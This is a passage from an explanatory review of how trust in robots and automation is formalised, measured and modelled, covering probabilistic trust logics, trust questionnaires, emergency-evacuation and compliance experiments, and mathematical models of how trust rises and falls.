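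Huang and colleagues prove this using an older result about probabilistic automata. These are simple machines that read a string of letters and move at random between states, with probabilities that depend on each letter. The older result is that no algorithm can always determine whether some string will leave such a machine in an "accepting" state with at least a given probability. The proof turns the machine into a game with one agent, who sees the letters but not the machine's state. The agent's belief that the machine is in an accepting state then equals the probability that the letters would put it there. A program that could always tell whether this belief can reach a given level would therefore also solve the automaton problem, which is impossible.

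This proof needs only one agent with one belief, and no goals, intentions or trust. Simplifying the agents' psychology would therefore not make the problem decidable, so Huang and colleagues restrict the formulas and the models instead. They describe three restricted versions, called fragments, that a program can always check.

| Fragment | Main restrictions | A question it might answer | Cost of checking |
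|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (BPRTL*) | No "always" or open-ended "eventually", and a fixed limit on beliefs about beliefs | Will the worker's trust reach 0.8 within ten steps? | At most exponential time |
| Long-run (PRTL₁*) | One agent's beliefs and trust, with no nesting. Intentions cannot depend on beliefs, and the answers must depend on which states the agent thinks possible, not on their exact probabilities | Will the worker's trust always stay at 0.8 or above? | Polynomial memory |
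| Certainty (PQRTL₁*) | Only complete certainty or complete trust, about facts that stay true once they become true | After a batch arrives, is the worker at least 95% likely to become certain that it did? | Polynomial time |

In the bounded fragment, a formula covers only a fixed number of future steps, so the program has a finite set of histories to check. Engineers already add deadlines to liveness requirements, so they may not mind this restriction much. Huang and colleagues consider the bounded fragment the best basis for working software and the other two less practical.

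They also suggest letting agents forget. PRTL* assumes that agents remember every observation they have made, which is unrealistic for a worker on the four-hundredth delivery. Discarding observations after a suitable time would make the model more realistic and the problem decidable.

### What the engineer has to supply

Someone has to fill in the model before a program can check anything. For the medicine robot, much of this is ordinary engineering. Test runs can show how often the robot gets stuck, its software determines what it will do in each mode, and its display determines what the worker can see.

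The worker is much harder to model. An engineer would have to specify the worker's possible goals, the actions that follow from each, how strongly the worker must believe something before changing plans, and what the worker initially expects of the robot. Testing the robot alone can't provide this information.

In the trust game, the expectations almost entirely determine the answer. Alice's disposition trust is 1/2 because the modeller set her initial probability that Bob is an investor to 1/2. If that probability had been 0.9, her trust would have been 0.9. Longer games, in which agents learn from repeated encounters, would depend less directly on the starting figures, but the paper does not work through one.

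When nothing is known about an agent, Huang and colleagues suggest giving every possibility the same probability. The result depends on how the engineer divides up the possibilities, so the method is less neutral than it sounds. If we split the opportunists into cautious and reckless ones, Bob could be any of three types, each with a probability of 1/3. Alice's disposition trust then drops from 1/2 to 1/3, even though both sorts of opportunist behave identically.

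Better figures could come from past experience, social norms or "trust sensors", which estimate trust from signals such as brain activity. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* instead fits a numerical model to the responses of 51 participants. With any of these methods, someone still has to find out what particular people expect. PRTL* therefore moves the difficulty of specifying trust from the requirement to the assumptions behind it.

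That can still be useful, because an engineer who has written down a worker's assumed expectations can change them and rerun the check to find out which kinds of worker would never come to trust the robot, or would trust it too readily. A vague requirement can't be tested this way. But a positive result would guarantee only that the imagined worker trusts the robot.

### Whether the result is trust

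Even if an engineer knew a worker's expectations exactly, the number PRTL* produced would differ from trust as Lee and See define it.

One difference concerns vulnerability, which their definition requires. The amounts of money in the trust game do not enter the calculation of trust. Huang and colleagues include them only through labels on states, such as "Alice is richer than Bob". If Alice invested 10,000 dollars instead of 10, and her expectations about Bob stayed the same, she would trust him exactly as much. A modeller could make her demand more trust before taking a bigger risk, but that would change her decision rule and not her trust.

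The formulas also allow Alice to "trust" Bob to do something she doesn't want. In one of the paper's examples, she trusts him, with a probability of at least 0.9, to keep the money for himself. Most people would call that distrust. Mayer and colleagues excluded this case when they distinguished trust from predictability. Engineers can avoid the problem by writing formulas only about outcomes the trusting person wants, but the logic doesn't require them to.

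Finally, PRTL* does not represent feelings, so it always assigns the same trust to two workers with the same expectations and observations. The logic describes something closer to perceived trustworthiness, as judged by an ideal reasoner who never forgets anything and always updates correctly. This is still an idealised human state of mind, and more recent formalisms that use the word "trust" represent even less of what a person thinks and feels.

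### Three other meanings of "trust"

*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) treats trust as a set of data sources that an agent assumes to be accurate. In its example, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 to announce two explosions at the White House. Within two minutes the S&P 500, an index of American shares, had fallen by 0.95%. The paper attributes the fall to trading programs that monitored the news.

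They model the episode with three possible situations. In one, the White House is safe and the agency tweets about a wedding. In another, the White House is safe and the tweet about explosions is false. In the last, the explosions are real and the tweet is true. Anyone who reads the tweet can rule out the wedding. A reader who trusts the account also rules out the false tweet, and is left believing that the explosions happened and the economy will suffer. The formula

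$$\mathsf{B}^{T}_{X}\,\varphi$$

expresses this kind of reasoning. It means that an agent who trusts the sources in T, and knows the data in X, will believe φ.

In the new logic, trust gives rise to beliefs, which is the reverse of PRTL*. The new logic is also much easier to compute with, since a program can check any formula on a finite model in polynomial time. It separates trust in a source from the source's accuracy. In a hospital, it could show what a worker will wrongly believe if they trust the robot's "delivered" message while the robot is stuck in a lift.

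But the logic takes the set of trusted sources as an input. It doesn't represent why the worker trusts the message, how strongly, or whether a few false messages would change that. If the trusted sources contradict the evidence, no possible situation remains, so the agent counts as believing everything, including contradictions. Jiang and colleagues accept that such an agent should trust something else, but their logic doesn't determine what. The set could equally describe a person's attitude or a setting in a trading program.

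Oliver and Kuure (2026), in *Modelling Trust and Trusted Systems*, are concerned with computers that have to prove what software they are running. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the arrows between them. In their model, the arrows form a chain:

$$\text{machine}\xrightarrow{\ attest\ }\text{claims}\xrightarrow{\ verify\ }\text{results}\xrightarrow{\ decide\ }\text{decision}$$

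A machine supplies evidence, such as a signed record of its firmware. A server compares this evidence with the expected values, and a policy then assigns the machine a level of trust. One example has six levels, from complete failure to full trust, with intermediate levels for cases such as a machine that passes every check but is new to the network. Some levels are not ranked against each other. For example, a machine that has proved its identity but not that its software is correct is neither more nor less trusted than one with the right software but no signature.

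In this model, trust is a decision about a machine, and trustworthiness has an unusual meaning, the ability to supply evidence that someone can verify. If an intruder replaces a robot's firmware while the robot is switched off, the robot will pass its identity check when it restarts, but the record of its firmware will no longer match, and it will fall to the lowest level of trust. The model handles this attack well. It would also give full trust to a robot that has the approved firmware but keeps getting lost, because the evidence concerns which software is running, not how well it works. People write the policy, but no person's attitude is part of the chain.

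The third formalism grew out of an attempt to use proofs in place of trust. In *Trust by design*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) model a shop's refund department and prove that the model follows four rules. Only authorised staff may decide a claim, nobody may decide their own, each claim may change hands at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. They prove the last rule by combining small proofs about separate parts of the department.

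Such proofs apply only to the model, and a real employee can make a mistake or cheat. Fettke and Reisig (2026), in *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose checking the department while it runs. Outsiders would receive records of each step and compare what really happened, what the records show and what the model allows. If Leo has no authority over hats and the records show him approving a refund for a hat, outsiders would see the mismatch at once. A violation that nobody records stays hidden. A breach of the rule that every claim must end in a decision is also hard to detect, because an undecided claim might still get one tomorrow.

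Fettke and Reisig consider continuous trust achieved when the observed processes match the real ones. A department that breaks its own rules would pass this test if its records were accurate, even though the records are meant to let outsiders catch such breaches. The proposal is at an early stage, and Fettke and Reisig leave further formalisation and the necessary software to future work.

The outsiders are people, and the aim is to give them good grounds for trust, but the model does not represent what they think or feel. Their constant checking might even suggest a lack of trust.

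## How is trust measured, and does what people say match what they do?

To use a formal model of trust, researchers have to measure what a person expects of a machine. They can ask people how much they trust the machine, watch what they do with it, or record signals from their bodies. In the hospital, a researcher could give the worker a questionnaire, count how often she sends the robot off alone, or attach sensors to her skin. These methods often give conflicting results, even for the same person and robot.

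### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust because they are cheap and easy to use. The best known is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust and seven express trust. Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the distrust statements, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and then average all 12.

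Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales found several flaws in how Jian's team built the scale. The team tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements. The reviewers also noted that the groups of words behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines.

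Scores on the scale may also be too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale skews towards positive ratings. The order of the statements could contribute, because the distrust statements come first and a person who has just denied that a robot is deceptive or harmful may keep answering in its favour.

The wording could raise scores too, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a worker sees nothing deceptive or harmful about the medicine robot and gives all five distrust statements a 1. She has no particular confidence in it either, so she gives the other seven a 4, the middle of the scale. Her score is

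$$\frac{5\times 7+7\times 4}{12}=5.25$$

She looks fairly trusting, although all she has really said is that the robot isn't out to trick or hurt anyone.

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire, such as by reordering or dropping some of its statements, can easily undo the validation. Many researchers write their own questions instead. One review counted 30 separate scales for trust in technology, along with many single questions, which makes it hard to compare studies.

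Jian's scale went largely unchecked for more than 20 years. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a much fuller test. In one study, 270 Americans each read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan, or an app that diagnoses illness. The system performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. Readers of the favourable stories gave trust scores 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. A second study varied the system's integrity instead of its performance and found gaps of a similar size.

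The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. A model that included trust scores, personal details and the version of the story accounted for more than 70% of the variation in their intentions. The researchers then cut the scale to three statements so that others can measure trust repeatedly during a task with only brief interruptions.

These are good results for a questionnaire, but nobody in the two studies rode in a car or took an app's medical advice. Participants rated statements such as "I am confident in the system" and then, in the same sitting, statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". People who like to be consistent would give similar ratings to both, creating a strong link between them whatever those people might do in practice.

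Jian's team thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, but the ratings fell into two groups, with most of the distrust statements in one and the trust statements in the other. If these are separate attitudes, a single average can make people with very different attitudes look similar. A worker who is both very confident in the robot and very suspicious of it, and so gives all 12 statements a 7, scores 4.5 once the distrust ratings are reversed. A worker with no strong feelings either way gives every statement a 4 and scores 4.

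Other questionnaires measure several parts of trust separately. Bonnie Muir, who studied the operators of automated industrial plants, asked them how predictable and dependable a machine was and how much faith they had in it. A newer questionnaire by Malle and Ullman, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, has people rate whether a robot is reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Reliability and competence make up "performance trust", and the rest make up "moral trust". People can also answer "Does Not Fit" if they don't think a quality such as benevolence applies to the robot.

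### Behaviour and bodily signals

Researchers who doubt questionnaires can instead record whether people hand a task to the machine, comply with its advice or check its work. Some have people bet on the machine's success. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a split in robotics between those who think people should report their own trust and those who define trust as compliance with a robot's instructions.

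In a typical compliance experiment, a person meets a robot that works well or badly, the robot makes a request, and the researchers count compliance as trust (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*). But compliance is a form of reliance, and participants may comply to please the experimenter.

Compliance is also hard to classify as a yes or a no. Wagner points out in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people may start to follow a robot and then change their minds. Records of their movements often conflict with their accounts of what they did.

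Software agents make some of this behaviour easy to record. If an agent has to ask before it deletes a file, its log will record every approval, but not whether the person read the request. Someone who approves everything within a second may trust the agent or just be tired of the prompts. Another person might turn the prompts off but check every file at the end of the day.

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously without asking the person anything. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity, a sensor on the finger detects sweat through changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, and an eye tracker follows the person's gaze. None of these measures trust directly. A hospital worker may sweat because a robot makes her nervous or because the ward is hot, and she may stare at the robot out of suspicion or curiosity. To turn such signals into a trust score, researchers have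 to match them with people's questionnaire answers or choices, so any bias in those carries over to the score.

### The false fire alarm

In 2016, Paul Robinette and four colleagues reported an experiment in which people's behaviour surprised the researchers. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers, most of them college students, did not know that the experiment involved an emergency. Each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

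Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* describes a main experiment with 26 volunteers, split into two groups of 13. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It drove straight to the conference room for one group, but for the other it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before going to the right one.

While the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit in red and pointing with its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

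All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those 13 to ignore it.

The team then tried variants on 16 more people. For some, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Five people met an immobilised robot. For another six, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most of those six still did not leave the way they had come in.

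Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the variants must have followed it too.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes a passage from the researchers' paper in which they worry that "participants seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after seeing it fail. In Lee and See's terms, these volunteers had evidence of the robot's poor performance, but its purpose was written on its side.

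A volunteer might reasonably have followed the robot, assuming that a building's emergency robot had information about where the fire was even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. That assumption does not justify following a robot that points into a dark, blocked room.

### People on a screen behave differently

The same laboratory had got different results from simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to let a robot guide them. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations of this type, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

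A later simulation used an office much like the real one. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, recruited 480 people online, led each of them to a virtual meeting room with a virtual robot, and then announced an emergency with a 40-second countdown. For some participants, a crowd of computer-generated people ran the opposite way. These are the percentages who followed when the robot led them towards the exit in person:

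| | Robot had guided them well | Robot had taken a roundabout route |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

Each group had about 60 people, so the 15-point gap in the top row could be due to chance, but the fall from 45% to 12% is far too large to be. Robots that stood still and pointed people towards one another did much worse, with at most 27% of people following them.

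Even with only 13 volunteers, luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the simulated office and the real one. If each person in the smoky hallway had a 60% chance of following a robot with a poor record, the chance that all 13 would follow it is 0.6¹³, or about one in 800. The difference more likely came from something about the real hallway, the real robot or the volunteers. Wagner's review says that physical experiments have given mixed support to his laboratory's simulations, and argues that people who feel in danger make decisions differently from people at a keyboard.

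### Why did they follow?

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Booth and colleagues report that several volunteers said one reason they followed it was its sign, which lit up during the evacuation. Time pressure alone is a weaker explanation, because the people in Nayyar and Wagner's simulation also had a countdown, and many ignored the robot. Nothing bad could happen to them when the countdown ended, though.

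Washburn and colleagues propose selective attention as the explanation instead. People concentrating on one thing can miss something obvious nearby. In one experiment, viewers counting basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit. Washburn and colleagues say only a third of the volunteers in the fire experiment noticed the doorway they had come in by, which would mean the rest weren't choosing the robot over that exit.

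They tested this idea in a university library, where students followed a delivery robot to an office and stopped beside an emergency exit. When the robot only made sounds, people noticed the exit in six of 14 trials. When it also spoke, they noticed it in none of six. If speech made no difference, a split this extreme would still occur about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. But a more engaging guide might leave people less aware of their surroundings, which would be awkward for designers.

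Alternatively, the volunteers may not have believed the fire was real. They knew they were in a study, and according to Wagner's slides, they gave the emergency low scores for realism. Anyone who thought the smoke was fake had nothing to lose by following the robot, and so could rely on it without having to trust it. But the volunteers' confusion ratings changed noticeably, and they said they trusted the robot, so disbelief may not explain everyone's behaviour.

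Washburn and colleagues add that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In an older experiment, households that had answered a short telephone survey were twice as likely to let a survey team into their homes for two hours. People who volunteer for a robot study have likewise already agreed to one request.

Another result from the library experiment seems to contradict the fire alarm finding. On a different route, the robot led people to a door with a sign saying it was an emergency exit and an alarm would sound. In 14 trials with individuals and pairs of friends, nobody opened the door for the robot, even when the robot waited there for a minute. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning.

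Washburn and colleagues conclude that people did not overtrust the robot. However, the robot could only beep, and several people had no idea what the beeps meant. One left the package on the floor and explained that an Amazon driver wouldn't open someone's door. Because these people never got a clear request, we can't tell whether they would have refused one.

### Low ratings and full compliance

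In the fire experiment, people's actions did not reflect the robot's poor performance. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues found a more direct conflict between what people say and what they do. They invited 40 people to a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend, who was out when they arrived. The friend's robot received them instead. It worked properly for some guests, but for others it carried out the wrong instruction and went in the wrong direction.

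The robot then asked the guests to do four odd things. They were to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it gave them to look up a recipe. Guests who had met the faulty robot rated it significantly less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked. According to Washburn and colleagues, 27 of the 40 guests poured the juice into the plant.

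The guests' explanations fell into three overlapping groups. Twenty-six said they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Eight said they would not normally have done it or went along because it was an experiment, and six expressed regret. Nobody asked the guests directly whether the experiment had influenced them, so the true number could be higher than eight. A few guests mentioned Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

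Salem and colleagues doubt that any laboratory can solve this problem completely. An ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real danger, and participants in an approved university experiment will probably feel safe whatever happens.

Booth and colleagues avoided part of the problem by studying people who did not know they were in an experiment. They left a small wheeled robot outside locked student residences at Harvard, where a hidden operator made it ask passers-by to let it in. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves slipping in behind residents. Only three of 16 people on their own let the plain robot in. When it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 did.

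In interviews afterwards, eight of the people who had been alone said that the robot might be a bomb or some other threat, and seven of the eight had helped it anyway. Six of the seven groups in which someone raised the idea had also helped. The numbers are small, and the interviewers asked people who had helped and people who had refused different questions. Still, these students faced what they thought was a real robot at a real door, and most of those who reported this worry had opened the door.

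### A care robot that contradicts its user

*Who Should I Believe?*, by Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), examines the link between suspicion and reliance in more detail. In the study, 176 people watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a robot that manages a family's health care. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that the right time is 5 p.m. Participants imagined themselves as the user, said when they would take the medication, and explained what had probably caused the disagreement.

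The robot's time won by 113 to 53, with ten people giving other answers. How people decided depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot was at fault | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the information | 35 | 34% |

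Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust, because many people followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. In the last two rows, 28 of the 70 people did so, but the other 42 did not, so suspicion made a considerable difference. Because the video never shows which time was right, it is also hard to say that the people who chose 4 p.m. trusted the robot too much.

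Participants' trust scores barely predicted whether they chose the robot's time or the user's memory. On Malle and Ullman's 0-to-7 scale, those who chose the robot's time gave the robot an average of 4.68 for performance, and those who chose the user's memory gave it 4.25. This difference was much smaller than the variation within each group and was not statistically significant.

The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. Half of the participants blamed the user when the robot gave no explanation, but only 22% did when it gave details from its records, which showed a change made through a family account. With those details, many more suspected another member of the household. Trust scores stayed about the same, so the questionnaire did not pick up this change in what people believed about the error.

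These participants watched a video and defended someone else's memory. People relying on their own memory about their own pills might side with the robot less often, or more often if they already worry about forgetting things.

### Students and a software agent

People using software agents often have to decide whether to let the machine act at all. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students asked it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they answered seven questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and whether they wanted it to ask before acting.

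For four of the tasks, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and the wish for approval was between 2.40 and 2.85. For the email task, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish for approval rose to 4.65. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without showing it to them first. One of them admitted telling it to send the email, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

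Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret at letting a machine act even though it did the job competently. They argue that high stakes alone do not cause it. Submitting the wrong assignment would be worse than sending a clumsy email, yet trust in the submission check was 3.80. The submission agent only gave advice, which the student could verify before acting, whereas the email reached another person and could not be recalled.

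The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate those two features. Students also rated the email as the least successful task, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result rather than the missing preview. A worse result explains their wish for approval less well, because they specifically said they wanted a preview.

The researchers assigned all five tasks rather than letting the students choose which to delegate, so the ratings show what the students would have liked, not what they would have done. In a screening survey of 64 students before the study, only 6% said they preferred to delegate fully. But a student with a deadline in ten minutes might well let the agent send an email without checking it.

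### What a trust score can certify

Suppose the hospital settles for a measurable requirement that nurses average at least 5 on Jian's scale. The nurse who saw nothing deceptive or harmful in the robot but had no confidence in it would score 5.25, so a ward of such nurses would meet the requirement.

Chance is also a problem in small trials. If nurses' scores vary as much as those of Wang's participants, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, an average of 5.2 from 20 nurses is compatible with a true average from 4.5 to 5.9. The hospital could not say with confidence whether the robot had passed.

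A trust score is more useful for comparisons, because any bias in the questionnaire affects both sides in roughly the same way. If two similar groups of nurses use different displays for the same deliveries, and answer the same questions in the same order, a clear difference in their scores is good evidence that the displays affect their attitudes differently. A sharp fall in scores over several weeks would be a reason to find out what had gone wrong.

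Comparing scores cannot show that the nurses' trust is calibrated, because the questionnaire has no unit that corresponds to the robot's reliability. A score of 5.6 doesn't show how many deliveries out of 100 a nurse expects to succeed. A researcher would have to ask her directly. A single score would also hide differences between tasks. OpenClaw's average trust rating across all five tasks was 3.72, which doesn't show how the students felt about the email.

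The hospital also can't use a trust score to certify that nurses will use the robot properly. In Salem's study, guests rated a faulty robot lower but still obeyed it. To find out whether nurses check a delivery after the robot has made a mistake, the hospital has to observe them, preferably during ordinary shifts and when they aren't expecting a test.

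## How does trust change as a system succeeds and fails?

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment records trust at one moment. Two nurses could both give the medicine robot a 5 after a month, although one started enthusiastic and has grown wary while the other has slowly come to trust it. To tell them apart, researchers ask for a quick rating after every task and track how the ratings change. They call these changes trust dynamics.

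### The juice plant

John Lee, who later co-wrote Lee and See, published an influential early model of how trust changes with Neville Moray in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each person controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each one automatically or by hand. They did 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one.

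Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each of two faults. A pump malfunctioned on trial 26, and the second fault appeared on trial 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted a single trial and the other a whole day.

The damage also lingered. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both brief and lasting faults spread over several trials. Lee and Moray therefore made trust on trial *t* depend partly on the trial before:

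$$T(t)=\phi_1T(t-1)+A_1\big[P(t)+\phi_2P(t-1)\big]+A_2\big[F(t)+\phi_3F(t-1)\big]+a(t)$$

Here T is trust, P is how well the plant performed, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random variation. The other letters are constants fitted to the ratings. The most important is φ₁, which sets how much of the last trial's trust carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 3 points. If we ignore the fault's delayed effect and nothing else changes, trust will still be 1.8 points below its usual level on the next trial and about 1.1 points below on the one after.

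Whether the operators used the automatic controls depended on more than trust. In a later experiment by Lee, a model that combined trust with people's confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. An operator who distrusts a pump may still leave it on automatic if they doubt they could run it better themselves.

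*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* objects that nothing in the equation explains why trust should be a simple sum of these terms (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). The equation is also hard to apply to other jobs, because someone has to define performance and faults again for each one.

### Three regularities

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) identifies three regularities in this experiment and later ones. Trust depends heavily on its level a moment earlier. Failures usually change trust more than successes do. Trust also stabilizes as a person gains experience with the same machine.

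Yang and colleagues examined the second closely. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, people chose by themselves, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

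| Person's first choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice reduced trust in the aid two to four times as much as good advice increased it. The size of each change did not depend measurably on the aid's overall reliability. A less reliable aid ended up with less trust because it failed more often.

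Trust also fell more when people followed bad advice and made a mistake (5.0 points) than when they ignored it (3.7). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the advice was wrong in both cases. However, people may have followed the aid when they trusted it most, so their trust would have had further to fall.

Good advice raised trust more when it corrected a person's wrong answer than when the person was already right. So a skilled worker might gain less trust in the medicine robot than a novice would from the same deliveries.

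### A model with two running totals

Guo and Yang built all three regularities into a model with very little arithmetic. It keeps two totals for each person, *a* for good experience with the machine and *b* for bad experience, and predicts that

$$\text{trust}=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success increases *a* by w_s, and each failure increases *b* by w_f. Each person has their own starting values of *a* and *b* and their own two weights.

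In this model, trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction above is its average. The ratio of *a* to *b* sets the level of trust, and the larger their sum, the less each new experience changes it. Someone with totals of 2 and 2 has the same trust as someone with 200 and 200, but one delivery will change the first person's trust much more. The model's predictions also stay between 0 and 1, whereas a long enough run of faults can push the predictions of Lee and Moray's equation outside the scale.

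Guo and Yang illustrate the model with w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. A worker might start with both totals at 20.

| What the worker has seen | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| One success | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| One success, then a failure | 40 | 70 | 0.36 |
| 100 successes | 2,020 | 20 | 0.99 |
| 100 successes, then a failure | 2,020 | 70 | 0.97 |

The early failure lowers trust by more than the success raised it, and the robot needs five more successes to bring trust back to 0.67. The same failure after 100 successes hardly lowers trust.

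The model also casts some doubt on the idea that people are unfair to machines that fail. Suppose a person gives successes and failures the same weight, w. A little algebra shows that

$$\frac{\text{fall after a failure}}{\text{rise after a success}}=\frac{\text{trust}}{1-\text{trust}}$$

At a trust of 0.5, a success and a failure move trust equally far, but at 0.75 a failure moves it three times as far. Someone who expects the robot to arrive learns little when it does and a lot when it doesn't. Yang's participants finished with an average trust of about 0.71, where the formula gives a ratio of 2.4. The measured ratios were 2.6 and 3.1 between trials that differed only in the aid's advice. Most of the imbalance could therefore arise because people have come to expect success, even if they weigh the evidence evenly.

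### After a software update

Long-standing trust is slow to fall, which becomes a problem if the robot gets worse. Suppose it completes 100 deliveries in a row for one worker, and then a software update makes it fail half the time. After ten more deliveries, five of them failures, the model's estimate of her trust is 0.89. For a colleague with the same weights who has seen only those ten deliveries, the estimate is 0.31. The first worker would have to watch about 133 deliveries after the update, half of them failures, before her trust fell to 0.5.

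Her experience makes her a worse judge of the updated robot than the newcomer is. The model adds new deliveries to old ones as if the same version of the robot had made them all. Guo and Yang assume that the robot's reliability stays the same, and they list this as a limitation.

People may react to a failure faster than the model predicts. Lee and Moray's operators had seen 25 trials without a fault when the pump first failed, and their trust fell sharply. With the weights in the table, the model would lower their trust only from 0.96 to 0.88.

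A modest decline in reliability is harder to notice than a broken pump, though, so even a worker who is willing to adjust her trust may miss it. If the medicine robot slips from 90% reliability to 80%, she still has about a 38% chance of seeing no more than one failure in the next ten deliveries, which is what she would expect from the old version. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people had trouble recognising such changes in a simulated robot doing a sorting task in virtual reality.

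### Where trust settles

The model also predicts where trust will end up. If the robot succeeds with probability r, then after n deliveries it will have had about rn successes and (1 − r)n failures, so

$$\text{trust}\approx\frac{a_0+rn\,w_s}{a_0+b_0+rn\,w_s+(1-r)n\,w_f}$$

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting totals. As n grows, these matter less and less, and trust approaches

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}$$

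If successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50, trust settles at 0.78 for a robot that is 90% reliable and at 0.48 for one that is 70% reliable. Trust settles at the robot's actual reliability only if the two weights are equal. If a person gives failures more weight, their trust will settle below the robot's reliability, however long they work with the robot.

A worker whose trust stays at 0.78 with a 90% reliable robot seems to undertrust it permanently. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) treats trust as the user's estimate of the probability that the system will succeed. By that measure, the worker would be undertrusting the robot by 12 percentage points.

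But a position on a slider, like a questionnaire score, is not a probability. The slider in Yang's study ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". People with the 90% reliable aid finished at 82 on the slider, but averaged 65 on Jian's scale and 72 on a scale by Muir and Moray. How much they undertrusted the aid, if at all, would depend on which of the three measures we chose.

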